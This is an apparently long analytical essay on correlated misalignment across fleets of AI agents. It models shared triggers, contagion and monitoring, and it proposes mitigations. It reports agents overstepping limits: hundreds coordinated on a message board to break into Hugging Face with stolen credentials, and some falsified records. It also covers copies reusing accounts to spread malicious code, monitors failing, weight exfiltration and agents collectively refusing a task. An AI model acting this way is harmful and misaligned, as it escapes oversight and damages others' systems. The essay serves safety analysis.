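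The same problem affects any attempt to measure how contagious the board was. At least two agents founded boards and about 1,200 used the main one, or about 600 users per founder. This ratio overstates the role of contagion, because an agent that would have founded its own board had no need to once it found somebody else's.

The incident allows a rough calculation of the correlation, with some guesses. The number of agents was published only as "tens of thousands". If it was 30,000, the 700 attackers were 2.3 per cent of them. The two-state model then gives a pairwise correlation of about 0.023 if few evaluation runs of this kind end in such an attack, and about 0.012 if half do. The 30,000 agents would provide as much information about the rate of such attacks as 43 independent agents in the first case, or 85 in the second. These figures apply only to this benchmark, with these models and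 without the usual safeguards.

### Why about 500 agents did not join

Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, but data on who was present suggest that the other two-fifths did not all decline. Wijk and colleagues say that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack, and had been there for at least four hours before it started, quickly joined in. The other rows below are calculated by subtraction.

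| Group | Agents | Joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All users of the main board | About 1,200 | About 700 (58%) |
| On the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | At least 480 (over 90%) |
| All other users of the board | About 670 | Roughly 170 to 220 (25% to 33%) |

At most about 50 of the 500 non-joiners were established users of the board when the attack began. The investigators don't account for the others one by one, but timing probably explains most of them. Some of the earliest users had small budgets and finished on 9 July, before anyone had found the credentials. Others arrived late. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including all 11 main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them. After that there was much less left to join, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents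 on 13 July.

The investigators describe only one agent that refused outright, after recognising the activity as malicious. There may have been more, since they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents understood that the attack was out of scope. Another agent refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that thought of alerting a human, but none did.

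The 90 per cent figure has problems in the other direction. Some agents may have joined only briefly. More importantly, the board's users were not a random sample of the agents OpenAI launched. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so its users were somewhat misaligned to begin with. They may also have been easier to persuade, because the board's example justified what they were already doing.

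Testing this would require transcripts from the agents that never found the board. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it shared by searching for contact with the board, so those transcripts can't show how many of the other agents tried to cheat alone, or would have joined in if they had found the board. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have.

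### Traces that outlast a run

The tests in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into public software are a smaller case with a similar mixture of causes. In July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Anthropic counted nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The rates differ mainly because Anthropic included about a third as many runs.

The runs shared a model and the same relaxed test conditions, which may be enough to explain why several went wrong. But the copies also coordinated between runs, and Anderson notes that they used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An account outlasts the run that created it, so a later run can find it and continue the earlier run's work. A pairwise correlation of only 0.1 would make the 122 runs equivalent to about nine independent ones.

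OpenAI reports a similar case after the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the software server and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had therefore influenced episodes that came days later, in a model with different weights and different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. A later wave of agents also rediscovered the message board and adopted some of its conventions, such as signing messages to prove who had sent them. Stopping every misbehaving agent would not have prevented this, because the files they left would have remained.

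### Doubts in a shared notebook

A channel between agents can also spread caution. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic described agents whose doubts about a task spread through a shared notebook until all of them refused it. Whether that counts as misbehaviour depends on the task, but the refusals were correlated either way, so an operator relying on the agents to cover for one another's failures would have had none left to do the task.

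The agents also had a common cause, since they all faced the same task and each might have refused it on its own. The notebook's effect is the difference between how many refuse with it and how many refuse without it. Because the agents influenced each other, a unanimous group of any size counts as one observation.

Agents also occasionally restrained each other on the Hugging Face board. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and suggested this on the board. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and none stopped the attack. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that treated the board as an authority. Some reported their concerns there when they could have looked for a way to tell a human, so those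 concerns stayed among the agents.

Laboratory findings on such spread are less alarming than the Hugging Face attack. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas pass between agents and, by Anderson's account, found the risks easy to mitigate for now. Anderson suspects this may partly be because the ideas that would catch on among real agents are hard to simulate. He may be right, because the board's most persuasive content was working tools and news of progress on a problem its readers shared, and a researcher writing sample messages would struggle to invent either.

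### Evidence from ordinary use

None of these cases gives a correlation for normal deployment. The most obvious place to look for one, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted against its user's intentions. METR's own evaluations produced 18, companies shared two anonymously, and the other 24 come from public documents. METR believes most of those 24 happened during real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its scope and concealed something.

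The catalogue can't show whether incidents cluster, because it describes each case separately, doesn't count the episodes in which nothing happened, and gives no way to tell whether two cases shared a trigger. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the documents it publishes with new models), and 13 of those involve Mythos Preview. This could mean Mythos Preview misbehaved more than other models, or that Anthropic looked harder and published more. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

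Redwood Research also mentions that Greenblatt sometimes sees milder versions of spread during deployment in his own work with Claude. This anecdotal evidence suggests that contagion doesn't require a hacking benchmark, but it doesn't show how often contagion happens.

Public attention probably distorts the record too. Several organisations investigate and publish when 700 agents break into a company, but if 700 unconnected agents each do something slightly wrong on different days, most of the cases never become public, and a few may appear as separate entries in a list like METR's. Known incidents will therefore look more correlated than misbehaviour in general. But correlated misbehaviour that did no visible damage could also have escaped notice, especially if nobody was comparing episodes.

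The closest thing to a measurement for products is a test OpenAI built after the attack, of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI's customers use. The experiments were preliminary, and they measured an average rate, which by itself is not enough to show whether failures are correlated.

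The effect on a swarm could be larger than the average reduction. If each agent had been 100 times less likely to probe shared systems, few would have found the board, and the first message might have gone unanswered. In the earlier contagion model, each agent would probably have recruited fewer than one other on average, and the chain would have died out. But the reduction may be uneven. If the production prompt worked well on most tasks but failed on one kind, misbehaviour could still be 100 times rarer on average while agents given that kind of task kept misbehaving together.

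## Would frequent misalignment be caught before it caused catastrophic harm?

Hundreds of agents misbehaving together are hard to overlook. The main reply to the worry about rare misalignment is that frequent scattered failures are hard to overlook too. A behaviour that occurs ten times a day produces 3,650 cases a year, and a developer who spots one can look for the others, find the cause and fix it before a catastrophic case occurs. If this is right, running millions of episodes makes a bad tendency easier to catch as well as more likely to appear.

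Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview supports this. Early versions used inside the company sometimes took reckless measures to get past obstacles. According to Anthropic's April assessment, its monitoring found several of the most important cases, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. Anthropic then added training environments that penalised the model for gaining access it shouldn't have or using destructive workarounds. Every severe incident of this kind that it knew of by April involved a version that predated its most effective training changes. The process worked because the behaviour recurred, usually in the open, before anything catastrophic happened. But Anthropic also admits that when it first started using the model, it didn't know how much risk the model posed.

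### Never, or at least twice

The April assessment also puts the reply in mathematical terms. It covers several ways Mythos Preview might cause serious harm, such as undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code or copying its own weights to outside computers. Anthropic's best guess was that a model that tried any of these would probably try more than once, so monitoring would have several chances to catch it.

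The argument supposes that the model meets $n$ good opportunities and acts on each with the same probability $p$, regardless of what it did at the others. The number of acts $Y$ then has a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly one act is

$$P(Y=1)=np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

A model trying to act exactly once would do best with the $p$ that maximises its chance of doing so. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p=1/n$, which means one act on average, and the chance becomes $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$. This is 44 per cent with three opportunities and falls towards $1/e$, or about 37 per cent, as $n$ grows. So even at the best rate, a model with many opportunities has about a 63 per cent chance of acting never or at least twice.

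A footnote to the assessment includes this calculation but mistakenly gives $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$ as the probability of acting never or at least twice, when it is the probability of acting exactly once. The percentages beside the formula, about 63% for large $n$ and more than 55% for $n=3$, are correct for acting never or at least twice, so the mistake doesn't matter.

A more serious problem is that the 63 per cent is the wrong figure for Anthropic's claim, which is that the model would act several times *if it acted at all*. More than half of the 63 per cent is cases in which the model never acts. At one act on average, the model never acts 37 per cent of the time, acts once 37 per cent of the time, and acts at least twice 26 per cent of the time. If it has acted at all, the chance that it has acted again is therefore 26 out of 63, or about 42 per cent, so a single act is more likely than a repeat.

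For any expected number of acts $\lambda=np$, with many opportunities, the chance of exactly one act is $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and the chance of at least one is $1-e^{-\lambda}$. Dividing one by the other and subtracting from 1 gives the chance of a repeat:

$$P(Y\ge 2\mid Y\ge 1)=1-\frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda}-1}.$$

| Expected number of acts | Never | Exactly once | At least twice | At least twice, given at least once |
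|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

If a model acts at least once, a repeat becomes more likely than not at an expected count of about 1.26. Anthropic adds that a model probably couldn't tune its rate perfectly, which makes it even more likely to act either never or at least twice. That is true, but if the rate is too low, all the extra probability goes to never acting. At an expected count of 0.01, there is a 1 per cent chance of a single act and almost no chance of a second. Most people would consider a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe without warning far too high.

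The argument is right that a model with the same small chance of acting at each of many opportunities has at most about a 37 per cent chance of acting exactly once. Scale also helps by making repeats more likely. At 10 million episodes a day, any behaviour with a rate above about one in 3 billion is more likely than not to recur within a year of first appearing in the records, if every episode counts as an opportunity. But Anthropic's $n$ counts only *good* opportunities for serious harm. If a deployment offers 1,000 of those a year, the model has to act on more than about one in 800 of them before a repeat is likely.

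The ceiling also disappears if $p$ varies across opportunities. Suppose one of 1,000 opportunities contains a trigger that makes the act certain, and the act cannot happen in the other 999. The expected count is still one, but the chance of exactly one act is 100 per cent.

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview's decisions "roughly independent" for the most common risks, except in attacks where the first act alters the model's weights or prompts to discourage later ones. It also concluded from two tests that the model can't reliably recognise a good opportunity to act. In one, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task without detection while doing ordinary work. When told to try only when confident, Mythos Preview attempted just one of the tasks and succeeded about 35 per cent of the time, far more often than usual. On the second test, which was of the same type, the instruction made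 it less successful.

That is decent evidence that a model is not deliberately holding back for one attempt. It is weaker evidence against in-context misalignment, because a narrow trigger can produce a single act at a single moment without any judgement by the model.

### Anthropic's August risk model

Anthropic's August report replaced the footnote with a longer argument. The report, published on 14 August, covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low but not negligible" in February. The individual claims in the August report would have supported "very low" again, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

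The August report defines risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after Anthropic's efforts to prevent or undo it. It separates the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exist from unknown kinds. It divides the unknown kinds into pervasive ones, which would be likely to show up in training or evaluation, and ones that depend on conditions narrow enough for both to miss. Unknown kinds count only if they are "severe", meaning that they could contribute to one of eight pathways to catastrophe. Six of these pathways concern Anthropic, and the other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

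For each kind of misalignment $k$, the report multiplies three factors:

$$R=\sum_k P_k\times H_k\times U_k,$$

where $P_k$ is the chance that the misalignment exists, $H_k$ the harm to expect if it does, and $U_k$ the share of that harm that nobody prevents or undoes.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Would Anthropic mitigate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
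| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No claim | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate claim | Low, after allowing for the chance that it exists | Likely |

Misalignment set off by a rare trigger that nobody has found falls under unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic argues that such misalignment is rare or harmless in much the same way that it argues against pervasive misalignment, but with weaker support at each step, so its case relies more on mitigation.

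Thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity that is true but of doubtful use, because nobody can measure its terms. It is also easy to mistake $U_k$, the share of *harm* that escapes mitigation, for the share of *incidents* that do, which can greatly understate the remaining harm. In a hypothetical set of 100 incidents, 99 do one unit of harm each, all of which the developer undoes, and the other does 10,000 units, which nobody can undo. Only 1 per cent of incidents escape mitigation and the average harm is about 101 units, so multiplying the two gives about one unit of remaining harm per incident, when the correct figure is 100. A shared trigger tends to cause incidents like the large one, because many simultaneous failures increase the harm and leave less time to respond.

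Most of the August argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Anthropic accepts that many of its other conclusions would fail if this were false, so the claims shouldn't count as separate lines of defence. This dependence may matter less for in-context misalignment, since an agent that starts misbehaving partway through a task may not try to hide it.

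### From repeated attempts to mitigation

The part of the report that takes over from never-or-twice covers harm that Anthropic can reverse, arising from use inside the company. It excludes deliberately mediocre work spread over many tasks, for which Anthropic makes a separate argument. The chain has four links:

1. A model that attempts something harmful will probably do so repeatedly.
2. Many of the attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors.
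3. Anthropic will probably detect at least one.
4. Having detected one, it will probably mitigate the harm.

The more often a model attempts something misaligned, the more likely it is that at least one attempt will be detected. In a hypothetical case where 80 per cent of attempts happen in monitored work and monitoring catches half of those, each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of detection. If detections are independent, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 92 per cent after five attempts and over 99 per cent after ten.

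The fourth link is what people do with the information. In April, Anthropic expected to respond to a serious case by undoing its consequences, searching for similar acts and patching its systems, and later by changing how it trains models. It had not evaluated how well such investigations work against a misaligned model. Its staff are also less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. That is a sensible use of their time, but it means they could notice an early, harmless instance of a rare failure and not investigate it.

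Thezvi doubts the chain for a related reason. Anthropic already detects some misbehaviour and tolerates it, and he isn't convinced that the dangerous kind would look any different. If an agent bypasses a restriction 200 times to finish a task faster, the 201st case may not alarm anyone. He also notes that Anthropic discovered the break-ins during its cyber evaluations only when it looked back through the records.

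By Anthropic's own account, cited in a follow-up letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents occurred in outside evaluations, so the delay doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would notice a problem in its own staff's use of Claude. It does show that a record of a problem can exist for months before anyone checks it for that problem.

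### How a shared trigger affects each link

A shared trigger removes the weakness in the never-or-twice argument. In the two-state model, a trigger day produces about 10,000 failures, so a failure almost never occurs alone, and a developer who sees one can be nearly sure there are thousands more. Anthropic's first link is therefore stronger when failures share a trigger than when they are scattered.

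The second link becomes less certain when attempts share a trigger. Scattered attempts would fall in monitored and unmonitored work roughly in proportion to how much there is of each. But a trigger found only in one product's instructions, or in one type of task, produces all its attempts there. The developer will see many of them if it monitors that work and none if it doesn't. An average over the whole deployment is little help in predicting which will happen.

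On the third link, a large number of failures makes detection easier. Suppose the 10,000 failures are spread evenly over 24 hours, or about 417 an hour. A monitor that caught only one in 100 would be expected to flag its first case within about 15 minutes. This assumes that its misses are independent, but a common cause tends to make agents misbehave in similar ways. If a monitor misses one misaligned act in ten and each miss is a matter of chance, the probability of missing ten in a row is one in 10 billion. If it instead fails to recognise one whole type of behaviour, and the trigger produces that type, it will miss every act, whether there are ten or 10,000.

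The trigger may also affect the monitor. Developers often use one model to read transcripts of another's work, and a transcript can contain the text that misaligned the agent. Anthropic noted in April that agents which rarely misbehave can supervise other agents only if the agents' failures are likely to be independent. It also ran small tests with scenarios that might have led Claude, as monitor, to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of the same model. It saw nothing concerning, though the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Using a different model as the monitor should reduce this risk, since text that misaligns one model won't necessarily affect another.

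Shared triggers weaken the fourth link most. Suppose some harm requires 1,000 failures, like the bank run described earlier. Independent failures at ten a day would take 100 days to reach that number, even if all of them counted towards it. A developer that needs a week to investigate would stop them long before then. On a trigger day, the thousandth failure comes after 2.4 hours. Even if monitoring flagged the problem within minutes, people might still be working out what was happening. The attack on Hugging Face also drew in most of the agents on the main message board within hours.

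Anthropic argues that if text that causes misalignment, or a complicated plan, spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one employee would probably come across it. Early attempts might also fail to spread, or might cause misbehaviour that is easy to spot. This is a good argument about slow contagion, and Anthropic limits it to attacks that take days and damage that people can repair. It doesn't apply well when a common trigger causes many copies to misbehave. An agent that spreads a bad idea has to write something strange where somebody might read it, but a common trigger may be an ordinary instruction that employees have read many times without concern.

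### Acts that nobody can undo

Detecting a permanent harm after it has happened doesn't undo it. Anthropic describes after-the-fact monitoring as unsuitable for unrecoverable actions, where protection depends on blocking the action beforehand.

Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of causing permanent harm and a 50 per cent chance of leading the developer to stop all further attempts. If the attempts come one at a time, with time for a response in between, the chance that one ever succeeds is

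$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.98\times 0.5}\approx 3.9\%.$$

Without detection, the model would almost certainly succeed eventually. Better detection lowers the chance of success, but never below 2 per cent, because the first attempt happens before there is anything to detect. If a shared trigger causes 100 attempts at once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent, however good the detection is.

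The August report covers irreversible threats separately. It identifies two likely routes, in which a model either copies its weights out of the company and runs independently or sets up copies inside the company that escape its control. In either case, Anthropic expects to mitigate the threat before it causes catastrophic harm. Thezvi finds the argument about internal copies fairly plausible, because an operation large enough to matter would probably attract attention. He is unconvinced that the company could reliably prevent a future model from copying itself out, and he rejects the argument that the harm would be mitigated if one did.

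### Does catastrophe need several rare things at once?

Another reply is that misaligned episodes will occur and may escape notice, but almost none of them could cause a catastrophe, because the agent would need a goal that leads to serious harm, an opportunity to pursue it and the competence to succeed. Anthropic made a version of this argument in August, counting the steps a model would have to get right and judging that current models aren't capable enough. In its April assessment, it wrote that the main risk from narrow misalignment comes when the contexts that trigger a rare harmful act are also good opportunities for one. It expected such cases "to be rare, but possible".

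How rare catastrophes are depends on whether the requirements are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent acquires a dangerous goal in one episode in a million, that one episode in 10,000 offers a serious opportunity, and that an agent with both causes a catastrophe one time in 100. If the three are independent, one episode in a trillion ends in catastrophe, and a deployment of 10 million episodes a day would have one about every 270 years on average. Now suppose the goal is 1,000 times as likely to arise in episodes that offer the opportunity. The goal's average rate can still be one in a million, but the deployment would have between three and four catastrophes a year on average.

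Anthropic suggests that situations that look like good opportunities for a harmful task may also make a model more inclined to attempt it. The case studies by Lynch and colleagues are consistent with this, since in both the blackmail and sabotage scenarios the situation that gave the agent a motive also gave it the means. But the researchers wrote the scenarios to combine motive and means, so the case studies show that the two can coincide, not how often they do.

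The most capable agents also get the jobs where a lapse would do the most damage, and an average over all agents hides this. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more freedom and less frequent supervision than its predecessors because the model was more reliable. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the better guide for harder climbs.

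When agents share what they find, each one also needs less skill, because only one of them has to solve the hard part. If each of 10,000 agents has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a crucial password, the chance that at least one finds it is 63 per cent. Sharing credentials had this effect in the Hugging Face attack.

It is also doubtful that a catastrophe requires a catastrophic goal. Anthropic's February threat model covered models that pursue dangerous goals persistently, models that do so occasionally, and models that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. The April assessment excluded honest mistakes but included something close to them. A model trying to finish its assigned work might bypass a security restriction and leave the company permanently vulnerable, or start copies of itself outside monitoring to avoid a permissions problem. Anthropic considered such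 extreme cases possible but unlikely. In these cases the model's only goal is to complete its task. Agents have that goal in almost every episode, so the first of the three requirements is easily met.

The letter from Casar's office uses Mythos 5 as an example of an agent that misjudged its situation. Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It could make this mistake without wanting to harm the package's victims.

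### Do the small cases come first?

The severity reply is most persuasive when combined with detection. If minor cases are much more common than catastrophic ones, a developer will probably see the minor ones first and deal with the cause. This is roughly what happened with the early versions of Mythos Preview.

Suppose one misaligned act in 100 is catastrophic, the rest are minor, and the acts occur one at a time. If the developer fixes the cause after a single act, the chance that a catastrophe has already happened is 1 per cent. If it needs ten acts to recognise the problem and respond, the chance is about 10 per cent, and if it needs 50, about 39 per cent. Whether the problem is caught in time therefore depends as much on how many warnings the developer needs as on how many it gets. If it tolerates minor acts indefinitely because they seem harmless, a catastrophe will eventually occur.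 If a shared trigger causes 10,000 acts in one day, about 100 of them would be catastrophic, and the minor ones would occur at about the same time, giving little warning.

Minor incidents also warn of a catastrophe only if both have the same cause. If an agent cuts corners on difficult coding tasks, the developer may see many minor cases before a similar agent does so with serious consequences. But there would be no minor cases to notice if an agent misbehaved only after reading a particular file, in a job that gave it unusual access. Fixing the common problems would not remove this one, and might leave the developer more confident that the model is safe.

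Anthropic sees one advantage when misalignment never appears during training. The model is not exposed to the pressure that might teach it to conceal the misalignment, so when the misalignment does appear, it might be overt and much easier to detect than a goal that survived training by staying hidden. Detection would still come after the first misaligned act, so this advantage matters most where that act is survivable. Anthropic's definition also allows context-dependent misbehaviour to be careful and covert, and some of the agents on the Hugging Face board falsified records.

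### The argument from past deployments

Developers also point to their record. Anthropic argued in April that Claude Opus 4.6 and its other earlier models couldn't have reliably hidden coherent misaligned goals across heavy use, including in high-stakes situations, and that nobody had seen warning signs of such goals. It inferred that its development methods tend not to produce dangerous coherent goals, and probably not goals that appear only occasionally either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

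The absence of warning signs is stronger evidence against a goal that a model pursues everywhere than against one that needs a rare trigger. In the two-state model, a year without a trigger day is the most likely outcome. Earlier models are too small a sample to make up for this. If five successive models had all proved safe, and each were an independent draw from the same process, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next is unsafe would be 45 per cent. That is too pessimistic as an estimate, since Anthropic knows much more about its models than whether they caused a disaster, but the sample is still only five models, even if they produced millions of clean episodes.

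Mallen's point about misalignment that arises only on deployment inputs is also an objection to arguing from past deployments in this way. Past deployments contained the tasks people were willing to give past models. With a more capable model, people attempt larger projects, leave it alone for longer and let it keep more notes for later episodes, so the record of past deployments doesn't cover these conditions. The objection would hold even if the new model had the same dispositions as the old one. It is hard to weigh, because the same reasoning applies to every improvement in AI, and most have not made models adversarial.

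One of Anthropic's supporting arguments was that large-scale misalignment would be easy to detect. The company had also found it difficult to produce without deliberately training for it. The attack on Hugging Face made Anthropic less confident in this argument, though in August it kept the conclusion. Thezvi considers the evidence against severe context-dependent misalignment mostly an appeal to experience. He still thinks Anthropic is probably right that the expected harm is low for now, if only catastrophes count. He doubts that dependence on context makes misalignment much less dangerous, and thinks it might make it more dangerous.

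Anderson seems right that laboratories underestimate correlated failures, but that coordinated scheming would be more dangerous. Schemers could behave well during an audit, avoid monitored work and wait to act until several of them had access to something important. Agents that encounter the same trigger can't control when it appears, and some will be working on tasks where they can do little harm.

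## How could risk be assessed and reduced for a deployment as a whole?

Two developers can both report a failure rate of one in a million even if one has ten scattered failures every day and the other has 10,000 failures on one day in a thousand. An assessment of the whole deployment would have to distinguish these cases. Besides the rate, it would include the number of misaligned episodes expected over a stated period, the plausible number of failures on the worst day, and the conditions under which failures would cluster.

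The expected number of failures is the rate times the traffic. An estimate of the worst day has to specify how rare a day it means, just as engineers design a dam for the flood they expect once in a century. Few developers will have lived through their once-in-a-decade day, so they would have to build up the estimate from a list of shared conditions. For each condition they would estimate its reach, $f$, its chance of misaligning an episode it reaches, $q$, and the hours they would need to notice and stop it, $T$. If $N$ episodes are spread evenly over the day, a condition that they stop within a day causes about $Nfq\,T/24$ failures. Here are some invented entries for a developer with 10 million episodes a day.

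| Shared condition | Episodes reached | Chance per episode reached | Hours to stop it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the system prompt | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 250 |
| Reworded error message in a common tool | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 250 |
| Batch of tasks with no honest solution | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 2 | 420 |
| Odd text on a popular documentation page | 1% | 1 in 10 | 24 | 10,000 |

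The documentation page causes the most failures in a single day, although the system prompt reaches a hundred times as many episodes. If the developer could stop these failures in two hours instead of 24, the page would cause about 830.

The list will be incomplete, and the developer can rely only on the deployment's own history to assess conditions nobody thought of. A year without a trigger day shows only that such days are probably rarer than about one day in 120.

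### More conditions, fewer repeats

The values of $q$ have to come from tests, and most tests repeat a few scenarios many times. Suppose two runs under the same condition have a correlation of 0.5, and runs under different conditions are independent. By the effective-sample-size formula, 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 20 independent runs if they are split evenly across 10 conditions, and to about 1,800 if they are split evenly across 1,000 conditions.

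Suppose, for example, that half the runs fail under each of a few bad conditions and no run fails under any other. When bad conditions are rare, this gives a correlation of about 0.5. Ten runs under a bad condition will produce at least one failure 99.9 per cent of the time, so the other 990 runs add almost no information. The last column gives the largest share of bad conditions that is still plausible if no run fails.

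| Design | Independent runs it is worth | Bad conditions still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 conditions, 1,000 runs each | 20 | 26% |
| 100 conditions, 100 runs each | 200 | 3% |
| 1,000 conditions, 10 runs each | 1,800 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 conditions, 1 run each | 10,000 | 0.06% |

A tester who could create conditions for nothing would never repeat one. In practice, building a realistic company codebase costs far more than running an agent in it again. Survey statisticians have a standard answer to this trade-off. If a new condition costs $C$ and a run costs $c$, the best number of runs per condition is

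$$m=\sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If adding a condition costs 100 times as much as adding a run, the optimal number of runs per condition is 10 when the correlation between runs in the same condition is 0.5, and about 100 when it is 0.01.

AISI's study of agent propensities uses 12 switchable features to create 4,096 versions of each environment. This is an excellent way to measure the features' effects, but the study has a sample of only 11 environments for estimating how often an unfamiliar one triggers misaligned behaviour. Testers also can't design tests for conditions they can't imagine, so some of the conditions should come from real traffic.

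### What reliability engineers do about shared failures

Nuclear engineers have worried about shared failures since at least the 1970s, because a reactor relies on several pumps to do the job of one. Their beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each pump's failures, written here as $b$, strikes all the redundant pumps together. If each of $n$ pumps fails with probability $p$, the chance that they all fail is roughly

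$$b\,p+\big((1-b)\,p\big)^n.$$

If three pumps each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. With $b$ at 5 per cent, they all fail together about one time in 20,000, and adding a fourth pump would make almost no difference. Reducing $b$ would help more, for example by putting the pumps in separate rooms or buying them from different makers.

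The beta-factor model fits quite well when several agents check the same work. In the earlier example of a code change with one author and two reviewers, the shared trigger made all three fail together on one change in 100 million, which corresponds to a $b$ of 1 per cent. The model fits a whole fleet badly because it has no outcome between one failure and total failure, whereas a trigger day misaligns 10,000 episodes out of 10 million. The binomial failure rate model, also used in reliability engineering, fits a fleet better. It assumes that shocks occur occasionally and that each component has a fixed chance of failing in a shock. This is the same as the two-state model, with components in place of episodes.

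The data are a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Engineers estimate $b$ from decades of records on similar pumps and valves, but AI developers replace their models every few months and change prompts and tools even more often. Unlike pumps, model instances can also leave each other notes, so $b$ could rise during the deployment above the value measured before release.

### Targets per flight hour

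Aviation regulators set safety targets per unit of exposure. For large airliners, they expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from the accident rate of the whole fleet. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that systems in new designs should cause no more than one such accident per 10 million flight hours, and divided that allowance among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic conditions.

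The same method would suit AI agents. A developer would set a tolerable number of events a year and divide it by the expected traffic. But a target copied from aviation would be too loose. If one developer's agents run 10 million six-minute episodes a day, they work 365 million hours a year. At one catastrophe per billion hours, the chance of at least one in a year is 31 per cent.

Nobody could confirm the target by testing either, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead calculate whether a design meets it from the failure rates of the parts and the redundancy between them. They don't assign software a failure probability, but control how people write and check it. A language model is more like the software than the parts, but nobody wrote it line by line.

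A per-hour average also ignores clustering, for both aircraft and agents. Aviation regulators address this with separate rules that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is, and that manufacturers must look for events that could disable supposedly independent systems together. The single-failure rule may be the more useful one for AI deployments. A developer could check that no single file, prompt or tool reaches both an agent with dangerous access and everything that is supposed to stop it.

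### Releasing changes in stages

There seems to be no published trial of any measure against correlated misalignment in ordinary use, so the evidence for these measures is indirect. Staged release limits the share of episodes that a change reaches at first. A developer gives a new model, system prompt or tool description to 1 per cent of episodes and watches for a day before widening the release. Suppose there are 10 million episodes a day. If a new prompt misaligns one episode in 1,000, a full release would cause 10,000 failures on the first day, while the small release would cause 100, which even a poor monitor should detect. If the prompt misaligns one episode in a million, the small release would cause an average of one failure every ten days, and the developer would almost certainly go ahead with the full release.

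Software companies have long used staged release to catch ordinary bugs, and Reid and colleagues recommend testing multi-agent systems in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. Staged release would probably have limited the damage from Grok's faulty update. It also delays changes, which matters when the change is an urgent security fix, and it does not protect against triggers that developers don't release, such as dates, news or web pages.

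Developers also release whole models in stages. Anthropic, for example, releases its frontier models inside the company first. In its February 2026 report, however, it expected a substantial share of the catastrophic risk from sabotage to come from internal use, where models get powerful access earliest. The first stage therefore involves few episodes, but a single episode could still do serious harm.

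### Separate memories

Limits on shared memory help prevent contagion. Redwood Research lists several, including independent memory banks for different groups of agents, some agents with no memory at all, and periodic deletion. With 100 isolated banks, a bad note could reach only 1 per cent of the fleet through memory. But agents would lose much of what makes memory useful, such as what other copies have learned about a codebase. Memory could also be kept in readable text, but Redwood warns that this might be uncompetitive and that harmless-looking text may still carry misaligned goals.

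Mallen, who wrote the list, thinks three measures could remove much of the risk with only minor drawbacks: using the AI itself to look for trouble in the memory, repeated audits, and a monitor that can't read the agent's memory. He doesn't include separate memory banks in this group.

Deleting a memory removes misalignment only if the misalignment exists nowhere else. When OpenAI accidentally wiped its agents' message board, the misaligned behavior came back within a day, probably because it was already in the weights.

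### Testing again after release

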